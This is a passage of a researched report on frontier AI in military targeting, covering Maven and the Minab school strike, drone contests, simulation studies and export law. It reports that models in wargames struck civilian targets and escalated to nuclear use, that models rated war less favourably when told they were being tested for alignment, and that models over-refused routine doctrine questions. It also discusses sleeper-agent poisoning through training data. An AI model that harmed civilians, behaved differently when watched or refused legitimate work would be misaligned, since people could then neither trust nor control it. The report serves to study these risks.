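- Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI".

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the model with the system that contains it. Oninvest's summary of the Washington Post says that the system containing Claude generates target suggestions. Shortening that to "Claude suggested targets" turns a claim about a large platform into a claim about one of its many parts. The phrase "point of interest" adds to the disagreement. A site that software flags for an officer is not yet a target, but when time is short, little more than a click may separate the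 two.

Michael's statement is harder to reconcile with the rest. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that before the war, staff used Maven to cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Michael may have meant that people compile the underlying catalog of enemy sites, which Central Command has built up over decades. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, has acknowledged that AI systems helped staff process vast amounts of information, while insisting that humans decided what to attack and when (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express).

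The evidence best supports the view that Claude ran inside the software planners used to sort and rank sites, and that people approved the strikes. No published evidence shows which sites, if any, reached the list because of something Claude wrote.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

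All the accounts cite old data as a cause. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore still labeled the site as military when it passed its data to Central Command, where officers used the data to create the coordinates.

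In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the Minab school strike, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintain target lists. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. In July, three people told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

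By September, the officials involved in the investigation were describing a larger role for Maven. They told Bloomberg that staff had entered the site in Maven with its outdated label, and that the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. If this and the CNN report are both right, one system was displaying warnings while officers relied on Maven to catch the problem. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, which suggests Maven had no adequate check of this kind on February 28.

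Hegseth's cuts had also removed a safeguard by reducing Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school.

None of these accounts shows that Claude handled a document about the site, or that a language model rather than a simpler ranking program produced the recommendation. The names of the officers who approved the strike are not public. The full investigation could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released it by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

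When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June whether Claude had played a role, he replied that the company did not have access and "we don't know exactly how these models were used". This is consistent with the court record, which shows that Anthropic cannot see prompts on classified networks. Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not violated company policy, because a human made the final decision. A human probably did, but Anthropic has to take that on trust because it doesn't know exactly how the military used its model. It is also unclear from his answer how much the person who approved the strike could have checked.

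### Spoken orders for drone swarms

On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software that lets one person direct many drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. An operator might tell a group of drones to hold position and save power unless an enemy crosses a certain line. The drones must also work with poor connections, far from any data center.

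Two of OpenAI's partners named its technology in successful bids for the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. People familiar with the plan said the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). OpenAI called its involvement cursory and said it had made no bid of its own. It would supply an open-source model, which others can download and run themselves, rather than one of its frontier models.

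Even software that only translates commands has to make consequential choices. If a commander says "stop anyone who crosses the road", the software must determine which road, which drones and what "stop" means before it can issue an instruction. A diagram in one of the bids places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. The Decoder reports that several defense officials told Bloomberg generative AI should only translate commands, so the limit OpenAI described also had support within the military.

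Other frontier companies also took part. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* named Elon Musk's xAI as the only frontier lab to bid, but later reporting found two more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating its limits on autonomous weapons, so the company presumably considered some drone software compatible with those limits. Google's entry advanced, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

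### Drones that choose their own targets

Fully autonomous weapons are already in use, though they rely on a different kind of AI from frontier models. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026) summarizes an August 24 New York Times report that no human had guided the drone's final attack.

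Based on the wreckage, Ukrainian experts believe an operator sends the drone toward a place, such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out an object there by itself, such as a propane tank. The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting, so an operator could not have steered them. Inside were Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, with stored images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. A drone that works this way fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system, since the software chooses what to attack within the area a human picked.

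These drones do not appear to use frontier models. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that, according to Ukrainian specialists, the computers had learned to recognize several types of target, including gas stations. A small image-recognition model trained for one job does this. A frontier model needs racks of data-center chips, and a drone without an antenna cannot connect to one remotely. Limits on what Claude or ChatGPT may do would not have affected the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

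The evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed Jetson modules from two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence, because they rule out remote control whatever the code was meant to do.

### Ukraine, NATO, China and Israel

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests are publicly known. Both armies already widely use machine vision in the last seconds of an attack to keep a drone locked onto a target its operator has chosen. Some Ukrainian manufacturers doubt that letting weapons choose their own targets is worthwhile. Matviyuk of the manufacturer Aero Center told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects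 less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

NATO allies use Maven, according to CSIS, so they are the most likely users of frontier models in targeting outside the United States. But Maven can run with or without a particular language model, and an ally's version may not include the same models as the American one. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose armed forces have made AI integral to modernizing their targeting. It also notes that people compared the Iran strikes with Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza.

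"AI" in that list includes image recognition, databases and ranking programs that existed before chatbots. The list does not establish that Chinese or Israeli forces choose targets with frontier models, and neither country has a case as well documented as the American military's use of Claude. This may be due more to differences in openness than to differences in use, since much of what is known about the American military comes from a lawsuit, a freedom-of-information case and officials willing to talk to reporters.

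## How the models perform in tests of military decisions

The Pentagon has said little about its own evaluations of frontier models, so outsiders rely mostly on simulations to judge whether a general-purpose model is fit for military decisions. In these simulations, researchers describe a crisis to a model and record the actions it selects.

The best-known early experiments date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated and that most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues had models and national-security experts play a US-China wargame. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive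 than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's method to study targeting. Each simulation was a 14-turn air conflict among six invented nations, all run by the same model. On each turn, every nation could take three actions from a list of 30. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 30 simulations each, with 10 set in the South China Sea, 10 in Eastern Europe and 10 in the Middle East.

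Half of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets such as airbases, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects. It has no separate category for dual-use objects, so a bridge is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Drinkall therefore treats civilian strikes as crossing a legal red line and dual-use strikes as a grey zone that calls for careful judgment.

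The study uses four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per simulation.
- The mean simulated casualty value is the average number of civilian deaths expected from each civilian or dual-use strike.
- The maximum simulated casualty value takes the deadliest strike in each simulation and averages these across simulations.

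Drinkall estimated deaths for each kind of target by averaging the tolls of three real attacks from the past decade. The estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. If a model struck a bridge (5), a power plant (10) and a refugee camp (86), the mean would be about 34 and the maximum 86. The use of estimated deaths comes from American military practice, in which the defense secretary or the president must approve a strike if planners expect it to kill more than a set number of civilians. That number was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

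| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
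| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. For comparison, a program choosing at random would hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation, so even Llama mostly avoided them. But it did not avoid them reliably, and a planner should never have to remove a hospital from the target list.

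The increase in harm over time is more worrying. Across all three models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and civilian strikes became more frequent. A test with only one question per model would not have shown this. Planning software that revises its advice throughout a battle might behave more like the models did in the later turns.

Civilian strikes varied a good deal by model but little by region. Llama was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike a civilian target at least once, but the study found no significant difference between those two. Drinkall concedes that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. Some nations were also cast as powers that wanted to overturn the existing order, so part of the violence may be role-playing. The study had no human comparison group, so it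 does not show how often officers playing the same game would have chosen to strike a power plant.

### Newer models and the law of war

The three models in Drinkall's study are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included legal dilemmas such as human shields and military equipment placed beside protected buildings.

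Claude Opus 4.6 gave lawful recommendations 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 percent. Compressing the small models to save memory, as an engineer might for edge deployment, cut the weakest model's score from 31 to 7.5 percent. Even when compressed, that model took about 17 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the target was five seconds.

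Large models tended to misjudge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive for the military gain, a question on which lawyers can disagree. Small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Most violations happened because a model failed to identify the relevant rule, and the larger models identified the rules far more often.

The researchers chose cases in which the law was hard to apply, so an 8 percent failure rate does not mean that Claude would propose 80 unlawful strikes in a campaign of 1,000. However, the scores may be too generous, because three of the models under test did the marking, using checklists written by military lawyers.

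Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgment. Claude refused fewer scenarios than GPT-5.4 Pro or Gemini and had the best record on those it answered. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. A refusal can itself be a failure for an army. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) measures how often models decline legitimate questions about military doctrine. GPT-4o almost never did, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused questions about "weapons control status", a routine term for the rules on when air defenses may fire.

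### Simulated nuclear crises

This research uses nuclear scenarios to study how models handle escalation, and nobody in it proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

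At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, however badly it was losing.

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may account for some of the difference. The prompts also pushed the players toward boldness. One leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and another was described as unpredictable.

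Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, found much less escalation when they asked models separate questions, with no opponent and no game to win. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models threatened to use them more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

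### How the setup shapes the result

Three of these nuclear tests included GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched a nuclear attack in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

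Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a single question gives it one. The rest comes largely from the task. Touchent described a board game in which the opponent could not retaliate and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions required a win and did not mention civilians, so a model that launched was following them. GPT-5.2 has no rate of nuclear use apart from a particular setup, so none of the three figures is its "real" rate.

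Much smaller changes can also alter a model's answer. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but all five answers to an identical question matched only 43 percent of the time, which is hard to defend in a tool that advises commanders.

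Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was about 21. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and cut the average to 7. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 afterward. Most of this shift came from models giving less weight to success and public support, with no clear general increase in concern for civilians. An evaluator who makes a test's purpose obvious may therefore overestimate how cautious models will be in use.

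These tests also treated the model's choice as final, whereas in a decision-support system an officer can reject it. The officer might notice that a recommended target is a hospital and reject the strike, or might approve it because the software's earlier recommendations had been right. Testing the model alone cannot show which would happen.

The tests also lack real data, since most scenarios are a paragraph or a page of tidy prose without the duplicate reports and outdated labels that fill a military database. Researchers test the public versions of models, while the Pentagon uses versions such as Claude Gov, connected to its own documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that each combination of model, documents and tools needs its own evaluation. By the time a study appears, the developer has often replaced the model. Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6 about six months after Payne published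 results for GPT-5.2.

Simulations are better suited to comparing models under the same conditions and finding failures worth investigating. Based on Drinkall's study, a buyer has good reason to examine Llama 3.1 more closely than Gemini 2.5. The results from Li and colleagues are a good reason for engineers not to put a compressed small model in charge of choosing targets. Neither study can predict how many civilians would die in a war.

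### Khlaaf's case against commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security risk than models built for the military. After the Pentagon reached agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, she told DefenseScoop that published results suggested the companies' models would probably not meet the usual defense standards for critical systems (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

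An adversary can plant text on the internet that commercial models then learn from. This could create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers something harmful. Ordinary testing may never include the trigger. A military that trained its own model on data it controlled would be much less exposed to this kind of attack.

Khlaaf's second worry is the supplier's control over the product. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, and the chatbot began praising Hitler. Khlaaf took this as proof that a company or an adversary can steer a model toward any view it chooses. The danger is smaller on classified networks, where Anthropic cannot alter Claude once it is in service, but any tampering by an adversary before delivery would still reach those networks.

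Khlaaf warns that even when models are used for office work, small fabrications in routine documents can spread into intelligence and planning and eventually contribute to civilian deaths. For that reason, an independent assessment should come before even experimental use, and Khlaaf doubted that the Pentagon had left enough time for one.

The argument about training data is the strongest part of this case because it holds no matter how well a model scores. The claim about defense standards is harder to assess, since Khlaaf named neither a threshold nor a score. The tests described above don't settle it because they compare commercial models only with one another, not with purpose-built military models. Building a model for the military doesn't guarantee reliability, either. Maven's military image recognition did much worse than human analysts in the Pentagon's own figures. A small model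 trained on controlled data might be harder to sabotage but still give worse advice.

### Newer models, human review and field trials

Some evidence supports the expectation that newer models will solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' test, the large models committed fewer legal violations, which is consistent with the idea that most violations come from failing to notice a rule and that these models notice more. Models also committed fewer violations when they reasoned step by step before answering. However, Drinkall's figures and those of Li and colleagues can't be used to establish a trend, because the tasks differ. Chupilkin's results for much newer models also show that greater ability has not made answers stable.

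Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing" and that Claude led public rankings for resisting manipulation and avoiding hallucinations. Both qualities are useful in a military model, but a model that has them can still misjudge a strike.

The best evidence from field trials comes from the US Air Force. In its DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and several AI tools drew up plans for problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent of them were workable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 percent for people. In an earlier trial, AI tools worked about 400 times faster than staff officers, but some of their plans would have failed, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

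Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge of DASH-3, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the data and reworked the briefing documents beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is only one of 13 steps toward a finished plan. The headline comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. The Air Force did not name the companies, so the winner may not have used a frontier model. The published scores measure whether a plan would work and include no figure for civilian harm.

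Still, the trial deserves serious weight against the simulations, because it compared software with people on the same task. That comparison matters because the work would otherwise usually fall to a tired officer, who also makes mistakes.

The Pentagon mentions human review more than any other safeguard, and even Anthropic, which considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, accepts their use when a person makes the final decision. One DASH-3 participant described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Review should work this way, with a skilled person improving a draft, but it gets harder as the software gets faster. If a tool produces ten plans in eight seconds, as in the earlier Air Force trial, a commander who checks each one properly gives up most of the time saved. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old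 System* adds that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. Researchers can measure whether review works by planting known errors in a tool's output and counting how many the officers catch.

### The Pentagon's testing standards

Traditional military testing is designed for a fixed product. Engineers set requirements, an independent office checks the finished system under realistic conditions, and the armed forces use it for years. This process suits frontier models poorly because each model does many jobs and new versions arrive every few months. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that confidence requires both the companies' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests. The Pentagon evaluates models before putting them into service but has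 no common standard for doing so.

In March 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a system to test AI models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a platform that would accept any company's model and compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It would also simulate failing networks and attack the models with hostile prompts. The platform would fill several gaps in the academic simulations, the most important being that they include no officer. Chupilkin's result suggests that the platform should also run each test both with and without signs that it is a test.

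In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the framework's deadline as June 2027.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been reducing its capacity to check AI models. In 2025 it halved the office that oversees operational testing, and its 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The strategy also sets a 30-day deadline for fielding new models,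 so several generations could be in service before the framework for judging them is due.

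## Where laws and export rules draw the line

No single law governs a frontier model's shift from office assistant to targeting system. Lawmakers have instead regulated things they can measure or define: how much computing went into a model, what it can do, what a customer uses it for, where it is sent, and whether a weapon attacks targets that no person chose. A tool for summarizing reports can gradually become one for producing target lists, and nearly all of these rules would allow it.

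| What the test measures | Main rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP; US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ | EU threshold in force; US order revoked in 2025 |
| Capability | US cyber benchmark for "covered frontier models" | Voluntary, with classified tests |
| Purpose | EU exclusion for military systems | In force |
| Destination | US export controls | Chip controls in force; 2025 rule on weights withdrawn; June 2026 order on two Anthropic models lifted |
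| Weapon function | Pentagon Directive 3000.09; UN talks | 2023 directive overdue for an update; talks to continue until 2028 |

### Compute thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual formula is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per weight for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

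Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³), or 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta published similar figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model against hostile use, secure it and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but California used 10²⁶ again in its 2025 law on frontier developers. The example model used 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold.

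Neither number depends on how the model is used. If an army fine-tuned the example model on a million intelligence reports of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 2.4×10²¹ FLOP by the same formula, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute, so military fine-tuning on this scale would fall far short. The small computers in the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia ran models far below any of these thresholds.

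Training compute is a reasonable first filter for general ability, because developers can count it and regulators can compare it with spending on chips. It becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because smaller runs can then produce equally capable models.

### Dangerous capabilities and Claude Mythos

Biden's order was an attempt to regulate capability. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security" or to the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to reach that level also qualified. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, since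 users might get around them.

This definition was hard to apply because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. The order required the Commerce Department to write technical criteria and applied the compute thresholds in the meantime, so in practice coverage depended on compute rather than capability. Companies above the thresholds had to report their training plans, the security of their model weights and their safety test results.

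Concern about the cyber capabilities of AI models revived the idea of a safety review. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, a model known for its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model caused concern in Washington and Brussels, and on June 1 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to it, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

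Attackers and defenders need the same skill until late in the process. For example, a mail server might accept a 10,000-byte message labeled as 100 bytes because it doesn't check the length. The extra data could overwrite part of the server's memory and let an intruder take control. A model that finds the missing check has completed most of the task, whether the user wants to repair the server or break into it.

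On June 2, Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The law firm Lewis Brisbois says in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the emergence of new frontier models prompted the order. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must create a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

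Trump's order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could still become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. PPC Land considers the framework structurally close to Biden's requirement that companies report on their models, but Trump's version is voluntary and offers officials early use of the models themselves.

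The new test is also narrower because it covers only cyber capability. A model that excelled at ranking military targets but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Outsiders cannot check where that threshold is because the benchmark is classified.

### The EU's exclusion for military systems

The EU's AI Act bases its military exemption on a system's purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give two reasons for this: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defense.

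The word "exclusively" is important because many suppliers have both military and civilian customers. Recital 24 covers the mixed cases, which the examples below illustrate.

| Example | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company supplies a targeting program only to armed forces | No |
| A company supplies one image-analysis system to an army and a police force | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but the army's own use stays outside the Act |
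| An army adapts a civilian document-search system for intelligence work | Not to the army's use |
| A relief agency borrows a military mapping system during a flood | Yes, and the agency must make sure the system complies |

The Act can therefore apply to software in one office but not to the same software in another. This is a sensible way to handle a technology whose purpose can change after delivery, and the Act would apply to the flood-mapping drones that Longo worries about if border police began using them. But this approach relies on the user to notice and declare the change.

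The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not models. On a plain reading, a company that sells a model commercially in the EU still has the duties that apply above the 10²⁵ threshold, even if one of its customers is an army. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a version built solely for an army. Either way, the Act can require a developer to test a general-purpose model for systemic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the target-ranking software that an army builds on top of it.

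### Export controls on chips and weights

American export controls depend on what an item is, where it is going and who will use it. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licenses to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It identifies them partly by a performance score, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, just above the original threshold of 4,800. The department has revised its chip rules repeatedly since 2022.

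This score doesn't measure what a buyer will do with a chip, so other rules focus on the user. Exporters need a license to send almost any American item to a buyer they know is a military-intelligence body in China, Russia or certain other countries. The State Department keeps a separate list of items designed for military use. A targeting application built around a commercial model could be on that list even if the model itself is not.

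Weights are harder to control than chips. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model would take up about 800 gigabytes in a common format, small enough for a portable drive. In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule made exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries. It did not cover weights that a developer had already published, so it would not have applied to an open model such as the one OpenAI's partners named in the drone swarm contest.

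Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the department announced it would withdraw the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". No general rule on weights replaced it. The department issued guidance warning that a license might be required if someone used advanced chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence. It otherwise relied on existing chip controls, negotiations with individual governments and letters to individual companies.

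### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

One of those letters went to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

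The reasons for the order emerged gradually. Anthropic said officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, but called the bypass minor and common to other models. Just Security, writing before the letter leaked, guessed that the legal basis was a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Reuters then saw a copy of the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carried the Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) identified the regulation as section 744.22(b), which lets the department require a license by informing a company of this kind of risk.

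The letter apparently named a risk without giving evidence for it. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by News Times, 2026). Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

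Letters of this kind are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers. Applying one to every foreigner was new, and so was applying it to people who only use a model. Someone who chats with Claude receives its answers but not the model's weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that extending export law from the transfer of technology to its use raised legal questions about the government's authority.

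The order lasted less than three weeks. In late June the department let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first organizations were a small group of American cybersecurity firms, DW reported. Days later the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

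A test based on destination cannot separate civilian from military use. Under the June order, a Canadian nurse working in Ohio on a visa needed a license to use Fable 5, while an American officer choosing targets did not. Export law can keep a model away from foreign armies if enforcement works, but it hardly affects how the Pentagon uses American models at home.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy applies to weapons. Contrary to a common belief, it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does:

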